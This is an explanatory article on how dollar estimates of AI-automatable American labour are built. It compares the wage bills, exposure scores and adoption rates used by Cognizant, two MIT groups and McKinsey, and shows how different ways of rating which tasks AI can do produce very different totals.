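# How much work could AI automate, in dollars? The arithmetic behind the trillion-dollar estimates

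## The basic sum behind a trillion-dollar estimate

Consultancies, universities and AI companies publish estimates of how much human work AI could do, usually in dollars a year. Most of these estimates come from multiplying what each group of workers earns by the share of their work that AI seems able to do, then adding up the results across the economy. American employees earn more than $10 trillion a year in total, so a share of one tenth gives more than a trillion dollars.

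A typical example comes from *New work, new world*, published in January 2026 by the research arm of Cognizant, an American IT services and consulting company. The report rated 18,000 work tasks in about 1,000 occupations and concluded that about $4.5 trillion worth of American labour could shift from people to AI. Descriptions of the figure soon varied. Cognizant's press release, *AI Can Unlock $4.5 Trillion in U.S. Labor Productivity Today* (2026), presented it as productivity. Angelo (2026), in *Fortune 500 firm updates AI price tag to $4.5 trillion*, treated it as the price of disruption. By March, two Cognizant executives had called it "labor value" in *Why $4.5T in AI exposure is good news for human labor* (2026).

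The $4.5 trillion is what employers now spend each year on pay for work that AI could, in theory, do or help with. The researchers multiplied the number of employees in each occupation group by their median salary, then took the portion that, by their ratings, was within AI's reach.

### Tasks, pay and exposure

An occupation is a type of job, and tasks are the pieces of work that make it up. A brickmason lays bricks, but also reads blueprints, measures distances and calculates courses (the horizontal rows of a wall). Cognizant judged that AI could readily help with the last three tasks and scored the occupation at 20%.

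The wage bill is the total annual pay of a group of workers, found by multiplying headcount by average pay in each occupation and adding the results. Labour value is the part of the wage bill attached to a given set of tasks, at today's wages. A mason who earns $60,000 and spends a fifth of the week on plans and measurements does $12,000 worth of that work a year. This calculation assumes that every hour in a job is worth the same. Employers pay for the whole job, so payroll records don't show the value of each task. Some estimates weight tasks by importance instead of time, but that also requires an assumption about what each task is worth.

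Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks, time or skills that AI can do or speed up, as judged by the raters. In Cognizant's ratings, AI can fully automate 10% of tasks, can partly or mostly assist with nearly 40% more, and can't help with about a third. The tasks it can assist with all count towards the exposure score to some degree. Automation potential is a narrower measure, the share of work that existing technology could do if cost, law and habit were no obstacle. A job can therefore be highly exposed but have little automation potential if AI can help with most of it but complete almost none of it alone.

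The adoption rate is the share of work that employers and workers have handed to AI by some date. Displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or openings because a machine does the work. A high exposure score doesn't imply adoption or displacement. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI tools can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, about $1.2 trillion, while the adoption already visible, mostly in computing and technology, covered 2.2%, or about $211 billion. They compare their index to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the ground could shake but not when.

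Readers easily mistake a share of pay for a share of jobs. Project Iceberg's question-and-answer sheet, *The Iceberg Index*, explains that a score of 12% means AI overlaps with skills representing 12% of an occupation's wage value, not that 12% of the jobs will disappear.

### Where the numbers come from

For each occupation, the formula needs a list of tasks, a headcount and a wage. American researchers commonly take the tasks from O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles 923 occupations and holds more than 19,000 task statements, which its developers group into about 2,000 detailed work activities and, at the broadest level, 41 general ones. According to the Department of Labor, most of the information comes from surveys of people who do the jobs, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

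Headcounts and wages come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey (OEWS), in which employers report their workers' jobs and pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the May 2025 results for about 830 occupations, from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces that the bureau contacted over three years. The survey and the task database both build on the government's standard classification of occupations, so a researcher can match an occupation's tasks to its wage.

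The survey counts 155.5 million jobs at a mean wage of $69,770 a year, which gives a national wage bill of about $10.8 trillion. Employers spend more than this on labour, because the survey leaves out the self-employed, household workers and most of farming, and its wages exclude overtime and the employer's cost of benefits such as health insurance.

The estimate also depends on whether it uses mean or median pay. A few very high salaries pull the mean above the median, which is $24.51 an hour, or about $51,000 for a full-time year. Multiplying the number of jobs by that median gives $7.9 trillion, more than a quarter below the figure from the mean. Calculating group by group, as Cognizant did, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In management occupations, the median hourly wage is $60.83 and the mean is $69.84, so an estimate based on medians misses about 13% of managers' pay.

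### The formula in a toy economy

With those pieces in place, the basic sum is:

exposed labour value = sum over occupations of (workers × annual pay × exposed share)

Suppose an economy has 250 workers in three occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay | Wage bill | Exposed share | Exposed labour value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | $40,000 | $4.0 million | 60% | $2.4 million |
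| Engineers | 50 | $120,000 | $6.0 million | 40% | $2.4 million |
| Carers | 100 | $35,000 | $3.5 million | 10% | $0.35 million |
| All | 250 | | $13.5 million | 38% | $5.15 million |

The exposed labour value is $5.15 million, or 38% of the wage bill. Measured by headcount, the exposed work is equivalent to that of 60 clerks, 20 engineers and 10 carers, which is 90 of the 250 workers, or 36%. The two percentages are close only because of the numbers chosen here. If the clerks were 40% exposed and the engineers 60%, the dollar share would rise to 41% while the headcount share would fall to 32%.

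A rater's exposure score affects the total more when the workers are highly paid. Raising the engineers' exposure by ten points adds $600,000 to the total, while the same increase for the carers, who are twice as numerous, adds $350,000. In actual Bureau of Labor Statistics data, management occupations account for about 7% of jobs and about 15% of pay. The 3.5 million general and operations managers together earn some $473 billion, against roughly $125 billion for 3.9 million fast food and counter workers. Overestimating how much of these managers' work AI can do therefore distorts the national total almost four times as much as making the same mistake about the fast food and counter workers.

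The $5.15 million is the value of the work AI could do now, at current wages, if everyone used it wherever it worked. To get an estimate for a particular year, the estimator multiplies by an adoption rate. If employers hand a quarter of the exposed work to AI by 2030, the 2030 estimate is about $1.3 million. But "25% adoption" could also mean a quarter of all work, which would be $3.4 million. Published estimates use both meanings, so the reader has to check which one applies.

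The formula also helps in comparing estimates. Chopra and colleagues and Cognizant published theirs about three months apart and described the same country, yet one total is nearly four times the other. The wage bill explains little of the gap, since Chopra and colleagues put the labour market at $9.4 trillion, not far from the $10.8 trillion above. Nearly all of the difference must come from the exposed share, the factor that rests on judgement. The Iceberg figure covers digital tools but not robots, and it is based on scores for skills rather than tasks.

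### Labour value, GDP, profit and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces. Holdren and Grimm describe two ways official statisticians calculate it. One adds up the goods and services sold to final users, plus the change in inventories. The other adds up the incomes, including wages, and other costs of producing them. American GDP in 2025 was $30.8 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), so $4.5 trillion is a little under 15% of it. This does not mean the economy would be 15% larger.

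If AI takes over all $5.15 million of exposed work in the toy economy, employers produce exactly what they did before, and the freed workers find nothing else to do, GDP does not change. The money that paid their wages goes instead to the firms' owners, the sellers of the AI, or customers through lower prices. If the freed workers instead produce other things worth as much as their old wages, output rises by about $5.15 million, before subtracting the cost of the AI. The labour value is $5.15 million in both cases. Economists often use Hulten's theorem to estimate the GDP gain from savings. It multiplies a small efficiency gain in one activity by that activity's share of GDP.

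Profit is what remains for a firm's owners after costs. An employer who saves $24,000 of a clerk's time must pay for the software and for someone to check its work, and if competitors buy the same software, some of the saving will probably go to customers as lower prices. Profit also doesn't follow GDP closely from one quarter to the next. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, but corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

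Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so a sum such as "$4.5 trillion in labor productivity" has the wrong units. In the toy economy, if everyone works the same hours and the hours of 90 of the 250 workers disappear while output holds steady, labour productivity rises by 56%. This figure comes from the same assumptions as the $5.15 million and the 38%, and any of the three could be used as the headline.

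### What the formula leaves out

Cognizant called its exposure scores a "theoretical maximum". Its researchers listed factors they had left out, including regulation, quality control, workers' acceptance and the need for firms to reorganise. Their dollar total also assumes that work passes to AI without friction.

The formula counts an exposed hour as if AI removed all of it. If AI cuts only a third of the time clerks spend on exposed tasks, each clerk saves 20% of the working year rather than 60%, and the labour value per clerk falls from $24,000 to $8,000. The formula also leaves out the cost of using AI. If the AI and the person who checks it cost more than the wages they replace, a sensible employer won't automate the work, however well the AI can do it.

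The adoption rate is the only part of the sum that accounts for time, and the estimator has to get it from a separate source. Exposure ratings are almost no help in estimating it, since a hospital and a software firm with the same score may adopt AI years apart.

A firm whose clerks each gain a day a week can use the freed hours to take on more business, or it can dismiss some clerks or shorten everyone's week. The executives at Cognizant expect firms to take on a good deal more business. They imagine a plumber who uses AI to fit three bathrooms in the time one used to take, and who finds more customers because the job has become cheaper. They may be right about plumbers, but the formula gives the same total whether or not the plumber finds more customers.

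## How the best-known headline figures were calculated

Cognizant's $4.5 trillion is the easiest of the well-known figures to rebuild because a short box near the front of its report lists the steps. The calculation multiplies headcount by median salary and exposure score, without applying an adoption rate or subtracting costs. Other teams have changed one or more of these inputs, and their totals for the United States run from $1.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion a year.

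### Assisted work in the $4.5 trillion

The figures for managers illustrate how Cognizant calculated its $4.5 trillion total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted almost 11 million managers in May 2024, the newest data available when Cognizant published. Their median wage was $58.70 an hour, or about $122,000 for a full-time year, which makes a wage bill of $1.34 trillion. Cognizant's average exposure score for management is between 60% and 68%, so managers account for at least $800 billion, or more than a sixth of the total. They hold 7% of American jobs.

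Chopra and colleagues value the American labour market at $9.4 trillion, and $4.5 trillion is about 48% of that. The average exposure score across occupations is lower, at 39%, because the highest scores mostly go to better-paid work. Business and financial operations score 68% and computing and mathematics 67%, against 20% for installation and repair and 12% for construction. The main exception is office and administrative support, which is less well paid but also scores in the sixties. If every dollar of pay were 39% exposed, the total would be $3.7 trillion, or $0.8 trillion less.

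Cognizant publishes no wage bill of its own, so the 48% depends on a borrowed one. The excess over 39% doesn't. The largest wage bill that the official survey gives for May 2024, using mean pay, is $10.5 trillion, and $4.5 trillion is still 43% of that. (The 39% may also be a plain average over occupations, in which a trade with a few thousand members counts as much as one with millions. Cognizant doesn't say.)

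Most of the published total is for work that people would still do, with AI's help. The raters judged 10% of tasks fully automatable. If those tasks pay about as well as the rest, they would be worth about $0.9 trillion, roughly a fifth of the published total, out of a $9.4 trillion wage bill.

How much an assisted task counts therefore matters a lot. The report doesn't publish the weights, but its averages allow a rough guess. The raters graded tasks as not automatable, minimally assistable, partially assistable, mostly assistable or fully automatable. About 32% of tasks were in the bottom grade and nearly 40% in the "partially" and "mostly" grades, so by subtraction roughly 18% were minimally assistable. If a fully automatable task counts as 100%, those tasks supply 10 of the 39 points. The assistable tasks must supply the other 29, which requires a partially or mostly assistable task to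 count, on average, for around 60% to 70% of a fully automatable one. Cognizant also weighted tasks by importance, which could change the guess somewhat. By this estimate, if an analyst lets AI draft a report, then checks the figures and rewrites the conclusion, about two thirds of the job counts as automated.

Cognizant expresses doubt about one group, chief executives. Its researchers write that boards and shareholders might not accept AI in a chief executive's tasks, and they expect accountability to limit how far exposure turns into change. Chief executives still score above 60%. The technology news site The Next Web complained in *Cognizant put $4.5tn on AI job exposure, then hired 1,500 graduates* that Cognizant made no such allowance for financial managers, who score 84%, or for office administrators. The complaint is fair, although the doubt did not change the dollar total even for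 chief executives.

The report describes the $4.5 trillion as labour "shifting from humans to AI". In the press release, Cognizant first described it as work tasks that AI can handle. A few lines later, its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, used the same figure, with no change to the calculation, to say that companies "could unleash $4.5 trillion in labor productivity today".

The Next Web found both descriptions again in a later Cognizant announcement, seven paragraphs apart, and added that the company sells services for deploying AI tools. That commercial interest doesn't make the estimate wrong. Headcounts and salaries come from public data that anyone can check, so any optimism in the estimate is probably in the exposure scores.

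The $4.5 trillion also isn't comparable with the figure Cognizant attached to the first edition of the study. In a January 2024 press release, the company predicted that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) could add $1 trillion to the US economy over ten years. That figure was for output added over a decade, whereas the $4.5 trillion is one year of existing pay, so the difference between them doesn't show that the potential grew 4.5-fold in two years.

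### Two MIT estimates

Chopra and colleagues started with AI products instead of tasks. They listed more than 13,000 tools already on the market, used a language model to infer which skills each tool can perform, and reviewed the matches by hand. They then weighted each skill in every occupation by its importance, its prevalence and whether a tool can perform it. They combined the resulting scores with employment and median pay to calculate the Iceberg Index figure of 11.7% of wage value, or $1.2 trillion.

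The 11.7% and $1.2 trillion figures are slightly inconsistent. The authors cite a $9.4 trillion labour market, and 11.7% of that is $1.1 trillion. Reaching $1.2 trillion takes a wage bill of about $10.3 trillion, and rounding alone can't explain the gap. The cause may be the headcount. The authors took pay from a survey that they describe as covering 134 million wage and salary workers, but their model contains 151 million people, and switching between the two would change the wage bill by about 13%. They don't explain the gap of some $100 billion, which is small next to the uncertainty in the exposure scores but is a reason not to quote the dollar figure to a second decimal place.

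The smaller Iceberg figure, the $211 billion of visible adoption, is less of a measurement than it sounds, because it comes from the same exposure method, restricted to computing and technology jobs, where the paper says adoption is now concentrated. The paper spreads the $211 billion over 1.9 million workers, or $111,000 each, which looks like a full technology salary. But it also puts technology at around 6% of the workforce, or some nine million people, so the 1.9 million is presumably the number of workers whose entire pay would add up to the exposed part of technology pay.

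Chopra and colleagues tested the smaller figure against records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They sorted the states into three groups by usage and three by modelled exposure, and 69% of states fell into the same group on both measures, compared with about a third expected by chance. This is decent evidence that their exposure model locates technology work in the right states. It doesn't test the much larger claim about office work elsewhere, or the dollar value of either kind of work.

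Newspapers and magazines mostly reported the larger number, and some changed its meaning. In *MIT report*, an article in Fortune, Smith (2025) wrote that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the American workforce. The study's figure is a share of pay, and the share of workers is smaller if the exposed skills belong disproportionately to well-paid people. Smith also wrote that the study covers work AI can do at a competitive or lower cost, but Chopra and colleagues list economic incentives in their question-and-answer sheet among the things the index does not model. Smith did state, well below the headline, that the figure is not a timetable for job losses.

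Another MIT group made two estimates by running nearly the same calculation with different AI exposure scores. *MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics Launches AI Labor Exposure Map* (Berry, 2026) announced an interactive map by Pierre Bouquet, a doctoral student, and Luca Mouchel, a visiting student. They used official pay and employment data for May 2024, broke each job into tasks, and assumed that every employer adopts AI fully and uses it in place of people. In one version, they took the scores from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks what people use Claude for, and got work equal to that of 18 million full-time employees, worth $1.4 trillion a year. In the other, they took the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, a framework that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, and counted tasks that AI could speed up by 50% or more. That version gave 36 million full-time employees and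 $2.9 trillion a year.

Of the published estimates, these two show most clearly how much the exposure score matters. Both cover the same country and use the same pay data and task breakdown, so the choice of scores alone doubled the total. Neither source of scores is obviously right. Usage records miss work that AI could do but few people have asked it to do, and the 2023 scores reflect what experts and a much weaker generation of models judged possible. The higher figure is also uncertain because, when AI halves the time a task takes, Berry doesn't say whether the $2.9 trillion includes pay for the whole task or only for the hours saved.

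Bouquet gives the smaller scenario as 13% of the workforce and 16% of the wage bill, so the share of workers and the share of pay can differ even within a single estimate. The shares also vary by place, which a national average doesn't show. Workforce exposure is 20% in Washington, D.C., and 10% in Wyoming, because the capital has more office work.

### Adding a date and an adoption rate

In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) of the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, value the work hours they expect to be automated by 2030 at $2.9 trillion. None of the estimates above includes a forecast of when the work will be automated.

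They start from a much larger number, their estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, with "agents" accounting for 44% and "robots" for 13%. They count any machine that does non-physical work as an agent, including old-fashioned software, and any machine that does physical work as a robot. The 57% comes from the cautious end of their expert estimates, and the optimistic end gives 65%.

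For the dollar figure, they replaced the 57% with an adoption rate. They modelled an early and a late path for the spread of automation, allowing for the time needed to build systems, the cost of technology relative to labour, and obstacles such as labour laws and customers' reluctance. At the midpoint of the two paths, 27% of today's hours are automated by 2030. They multiplied each occupation's rate by its employment and 2024 wages, then added up the results. Three public numbers give a similar total. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 154.2 million jobs in May 2024 at a mean annual wage of $67,920, or $10.5 trillion in all, and 27% of that is $2.8 trillion.

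The industry figures come from the same multiplication. Health care has the lowest adoption rate, 20%, and manufacturing has the highest, 31%. But health care contributes more, $351 billion compared with $250 billion, because its implied wage bill is more than twice as large.

The adoption rate is a share of all hours, so if technology can do 57% of the work and employers have automated 27% by 2030, they will have taken up nearly half of what is now possible in roughly five years. The fraction of the 2030 potential would be lower, because technology will improve in that time. But the authors write that adoption may take decades, and note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. They also cite a McKinsey survey in which nearly 90% of companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains. This evidence doesn't rule out a midpoint of 27%, but reaching it would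 require much faster adoption than in the historical examples they chose.

Yee and colleagues attribute about half of the $2.9 trillion, or $1.4 trillion, to recent advances in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The other $1.5 trillion comes from technology that existed before, such as traditional machine learning, which finds patterns in data to make predictions. They also divide the total between agents and robots, with about 23%, or nearly $700 billion, coming from robots, which do physical work.

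The $2.9 trillion figure doesn't subtract the cost of buying or running the technology, so it is too high as a measure of savings. It also excludes anything that people might produce in the hours they get back, so it is too low as a measure of benefit. The authors call it "economic value" that the country could unlock in their opening summary, but define it in an endnote as the wages attached to the hours that could be automated. The figure is not a forecast of economic growth, since they add in the same note that the effects on GDP, productivity and employment would depend on how the freed resources are used, and that "those outcomes are beyond the scope of our analysis".

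They write that without the adoption rate, the potential would be $6.4 trillion in the United States and $28.7 trillion worldwide, the latter up from about $26 trillion in earlier research. The American figure is about 61% of the $10.5 trillion wage bill, which is roughly consistent with 57% of hours if the automatable hours pay slightly more than average. The worldwide figure is harder to interpret, for a reason found in the earlier research.

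### Adding up business projects

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, from June 2023, estimated that the technology could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, a range that is still cited. The figure looks like the other estimates but was calculated differently. The researchers listed 63 "use cases", or specific applications of generative AI to a business problem, across 16 business functions such as marketing and software engineering. They then estimated the value of each if firms adopted it throughout the world's industries. In marketing, for instance, using AI to write personalised emails reduces the cost of producing them and might also raise sales, and the estimate counts both effects. About three quarters of the total came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

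This method adds up the value of 63 use cases instead of starting from total wages. A use case that brings in enough revenue can be worth more than the pay of everyone who works on it, and the total leaves out work that fits none of the cases. The method suits a company choosing where to invest, but it can't be used to work out what share of labour AI could take over, because labour is only one of the things it values.

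The same report also contains a labour calculation, which is quoted less often. The researchers estimated how generative AI would affect more than 2,100 work activities in some 850 occupations worldwide. After removing the overlap, they combined this with the use-case estimate and reached a total of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion. The labour calculation therefore adds $3.5 trillion at both ends of the range, more than the low estimate for the use cases alone.

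McKinsey also wrote that generative AI would raise the impact of all AI by 15% to 40%. The evidence supports a narrower range. McKinsey valued other kinds of AI at $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion. The 15% comes from dividing the lowest figure for generative AI by the highest figure for other AI, and the 40% comes from dividing the highest by the lowest. Using the two lowest figures gives 24%, and using the two highest gives 25%. An increase of 15% or 40% would require generative AI to land at one end of its estimate while other AI landed at the opposite end.

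These ranges probably also explain the worldwide total from 2025. The top of the 2023 range for older AI, $17.7 trillion, plus the top of the combined range for generative AI, $7.9 trillion, is $25.6 trillion, close to the "about $26 trillion" that Yee and colleagues give as the earlier projection. If that sum is the source of their figure, it included extra revenue as well as labour, and the $28.7 trillion may not count only wages either.

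McKinsey has given its 2023 range of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion more than one meaning. The report describes it as value added to the global economy and compares it with the United Kingdom's 2021 GDP of $3.1 trillion, which suggests that it measures output. *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year*, an article McKinsey supplied to the business magazine Fast Company, calls the same range the equivalent of "global corporate profits". It likewise describes the estimated $400 billion to $660 billion for retail and consumer goods as operating profits. Both profit labels assume that competition wouldn't pass any of the savings on to customers.

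### The estimates side by side

The table gives each estimate's annual total. The implied wage bill is that total divided by the corresponding share of pay, or by the nearest available equivalent.

| Estimate | What goes into the sum | Adoption rate | Annual total | Implied wage bill | What the authors say it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, 2026 | Employees × median pay × exposure score | None | $4.5 trillion, US | Unpublished; $7.6 to $10.5 trillion on official data | An inevitable outcome |
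| Yee and colleagues, 2025 | Employees × pay × share of hours automated | 27% of all hours by 2030 | $2.9 trillion, US ($6.4 trillion without the rate) | $10.8 trillion | A forecast of job losses or GDP |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Savings and revenue from 63 business uses | None | $2.6 to $4.4 trillion, world | None | A gain that arrives without investment in workers |
| Chopra and colleagues, 2025 | Employees × median pay × exposed skills | None | $1.2 trillion, US | $10.3 trillion; $9.4 trillion stated | A forecast of job losses or adoption |
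| Berry, 2026, scores from Claude usage | Full-time workers × pay × exposed tasks | None; assumes full adoption | $1.4 trillion, US | $8.8 trillion | A prediction of layoffs or unemployment |
| Berry, 2026, scores from 2023 | Full-time workers × pay × exposed tasks | None; assumes full adoption | $2.9 trillion, US | Same as above | A prediction of layoffs or unemployment |

McKinsey and the MIT logistics centre both have estimates of $2.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion, but the matches are coincidental. MIT's $2.9 trillion is the value of the work AI would do if every employer adopted it today, counting the tasks that language models can speed up substantially. McKinsey's $2.9 trillion is for 2030, includes robots and decades-old kinds of software, and assumes that only 27% of work hours are automated. If McKinsey also assumed full adoption, its figure would be $6.4 trillion, more than twice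 MIT's. McKinsey's $1.4 trillion is the part of its 2030 total that comes from generative AI, while MIT's is a full-adoption estimate based on records of how people use Claude.

Without adoption rates, which makes them comparable, the American estimates are $1.2 trillion, $1.4 trillion, $2.9 trillion, $4.5 trillion and $6.4 trillion. The largest is more than five times the smallest. The wage bills used to calculate them differ far less, from about $8.8 trillion to $10.8 trillion where they can be worked out. The spread therefore comes almost entirely from the exposure scores, which put between 12% and roughly 60% of American pay within reach of the technology. Including robots explains some of that difference, but even McKinsey's figure for agents alone, 44% of hours, is several times the share of work in the Iceberg Index.

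The estimates aren't getting closer over time. Cognizant, McKinsey and both MIT groups published theirs within about eight months, between October 2025 and June 2026, so newer models can't explain much of the gap.

### Which wage bill to use

An occupation's total wage bill is its headcount times its mean pay. Using median pay instead understates the total most in occupations where a few people earn a great deal. For the 3.6 million general and operations managers the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in May 2024, the wage bill is $477 billion using the mean and $369 billion using the median. The $108 billion difference for this one occupation is almost a tenth of the Iceberg total.

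Cognizant and Chopra et al. both used median pay, which lowers their totals. Median pay describes the typical worker, though, so it suits a question such as how many ordinary salaries an exposed task is worth.

Part-time work has the opposite effect, because it can inflate the wage bill. In the official survey, an annual wage is generally the hourly wage times 2,080 hours, a full-time year. Multiplying jobs by annual wages therefore counts someone who works 20 hours a week in a café as earning a full-time salary. Counting workers as full-time equivalents avoids this, and it may be why the logistics centre's implied wage bill is the lowest in the table. If 18 million full-time workers are 13% of the workforce, the total is about 138 million, some 16 million fewer than the number of jobs in the survey. Yee and colleagues also counted full-time equivalents for their breakdown by industry. The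 adjustment matters most in retail and food service, where exposure scores tend to be low, so it should change the exposed total less than the wage bill.

The year of the data makes a smaller difference. Between the Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2024 and May 2025 surveys, the wage bill at mean pay rose from $10.5 trillion to $10.8 trillion, or 3.6%. The same increase in the wage bill Cognizant used would add about $160 billion to its headline figure, even with no change in what AI can do.

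All the wage-based estimates leave out benefits such as health insurance and employers' pension contributions. When an employer eliminates a job, total compensation is the better measure of the saving, because the employer stops paying for benefits as well as salary. If AI only saves an accountant an hour a day, the employer still pays for the insurance in full, and the salary too unless the accountant's hours fall. The McKinsey and MIT studies stress that they aren't predicting job losses, so wages are the more consistent choice for them.

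Geography can change the total far more than any of these choices. McKinsey's 2023 figure of up to $4.4 trillion covers the whole world, while Cognizant's $4.5 trillion covers only the United States. In the 2025 estimates by Yee and colleagues, the United States accounts for about 22% of the worldwide potential. If the same proportion held for the 63 business uses in McKinsey's 2023 report, which is a rough assumption, the American part of that report's range would be about $0.6 trillion to $1 trillion.

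## How researchers decide which tasks AI can do

Published estimates of the share of American pay exposed to AI run from about 12% to roughly 60%, largely because researchers mean different things by "AI can do this task". Some rate tasks from written descriptions. Others look for a tool that fits the work, or count what people already use AI for. A smaller group gives AI real assignments and has professionals grade the results. Every method also needs a threshold for counting a task, which researchers have set as low as a 25% time saving and as high as finished work that a paying client would accept.

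### Rating written task descriptions

The scores that other researchers borrow most often come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated more than 19,000 O*NET tasks. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the journal Science published the study in 2024. For each task, the raters had to decide whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering the quality. Quality counted as unchanged if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Each task got one of three labels:

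- E0, no exposure: an LLM saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with extra software: a chatbot alone can't halve the time, but software built on top of an LLM could.

Raters gave tasks that depend on images a separate label, E3, which the team then merged into E2. The labels don't distinguish between work that AI takes over and work that it helps a person finish faster. The team called the 50% line somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because raters could apply it easily.

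From the labels they calculated three scores for each occupation:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label. E2 tasks count half in β because someone has to build and install the software they need. By the human raters' labels, the average occupation scores 14% on α, 30% on β and 46% on ζ. About 3% of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed on α, 19% on β and 49% on ζ.

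The credit for E2 tasks therefore has a large effect on the result. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights. The number of Americans working in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with no credit for E2 tasks, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that no data can settle the weight, because it expresses how much credit to give today to software that nobody has built yet. That seems right for an estimate without a date, but evidence on how quickly firms build such software would help in estimating what AI will do by 2030.

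The same three researchers had seven AI models that anyone can download rate the tasks again. They assumed a 2026 system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office programs, and they told each model to split a task into parts and judge it by the part that takes up most of the time. The models labeled 12% to 24% of tasks E2 or E3, compared with 41% for GPT-4 in 2023. Six of the seven used the E1 label more often than GPT-4 had. After the team adjusted the scores to match how people use Claude, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

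Cognizant used a looser test. An AI model first graded each task on the five-point scale, then people reviewed the grades and changed them where they saw a need. Cognizant's explanation of the scale doesn't tie the grades to a time saving or quality standard, so two careful raters could disagree about whether a task is "partially" or "mostly" assistable without either being wrong. Between 2023 and 2026, Cognizant's score for lawyers rose from 9% to 63%, and the share of tasks it considered fully automatable rose from 1% to 10%. AI improved a lot over that time, but Cognizant probably also used a newer model for the first round of grading, so part of the rise may come from more generous grading.

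### Moving the threshold in the toy economy

The toy economy's $5.15 million of exposed labour value counts every exposed task in full, whether AI can finish it or only help with it. Suppose AI can finish a third of the clerks' exposed work, an eighth of the engineers' and none of the carers'. The table splits the exposed share accordingly and gives three totals, depending on how much of the assisted work the estimator counts.

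| Occupation | Wage bill | AI can finish | AI can assist | Finished work only | Half credit for assisted work | Full credit for assisted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $4.0 million | 20% | 40% | $0.8 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| Engineers | $6.0 million | 5% | 35% | $0.3 million | $1.35 million | $2.4 million |
| Carers | $3.5 million | 0% | 10% | $0 | $0.175 million | $0.35 million |
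| All | $13.5 million | | | $1.1 million | $3.125 million | $5.15 million |

Counting only the work AI can finish cuts the total by almost 80%, from 38% of the wage bill to 8%, with no change in the technology or in pay. Engineers account for nearly half of the total when assisted work gets full credit but only about a quarter when it gets none, because AI helps with much of their work but finishes little of it. The choice of credit probably affects published estimates in a similar way, since much of the best-paid work consists of tasks that raters consider assistable. By the rough calculation in the previous section, Cognizant gives a partly or mostly assistable task 60% to 70% credit, which would place its estimate between the last two columns.

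### Matching tasks to capabilities or tools

McKinsey's researchers break occupations into activities and ask which human capabilities each one requires, such as understanding language or handling objects with fine control. They then compare the skill level each activity demands with the level technology has reached. They count a successful laboratory demonstration even if no firm sells a product that does the same thing, so their estimate that 57% of working hours could be automated is a poor guide to what an office manager could buy today. They account for adoption afterwards, with a separate rate.

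For the Iceberg Index, Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if tools exist that a language model can use to perform the relevant tasks. They require no minimum time saving and don't test the quality of the result. They also assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to all others, so a tool that summarises documents for bankers counts for hospital administrators too. They acknowledge that this makes the index an upper bound.

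Elsewhere in the paper they call their estimates conservative, since they count only products already on the market and leave out the abilities of the newest models. Both descriptions can be fair, because the assumption about skills pushes the index up and the restriction to existing products pushes it down. There is no way to tell from the paper which matters more. Apart from the comparison with Claude usage by state, their main check on the method was whether people move between occupations with similar skills. Their skill profiles picked out 85% of the common career moves, which suggests they have described the jobs well but doesn't test whether the tools can do the work.

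### Counting what people already use AI for

Researchers can use records of how people use AI instead of guessing what it might do. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's records to build a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if it has a β of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings and appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude, or about 0.0025% of the traffic. Work that Claude does on its own gets full weight, and work in which it assists a person gets half. The researchers then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time people spend on them.

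Observed exposure is much lower than the theoretical scores. In computing and mathematics, the 2023 ratings imply that LLMs could speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have none.

A task can score low on observed exposure even if AI could do it. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, and Anthropic's researchers think that rating is right in principle, although they hadn't seen Claude do the task. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result may keep people from using AI for a task, and some people may use a different AI product for it. Observed exposure is therefore better treated as a lower bound on what AI can do.

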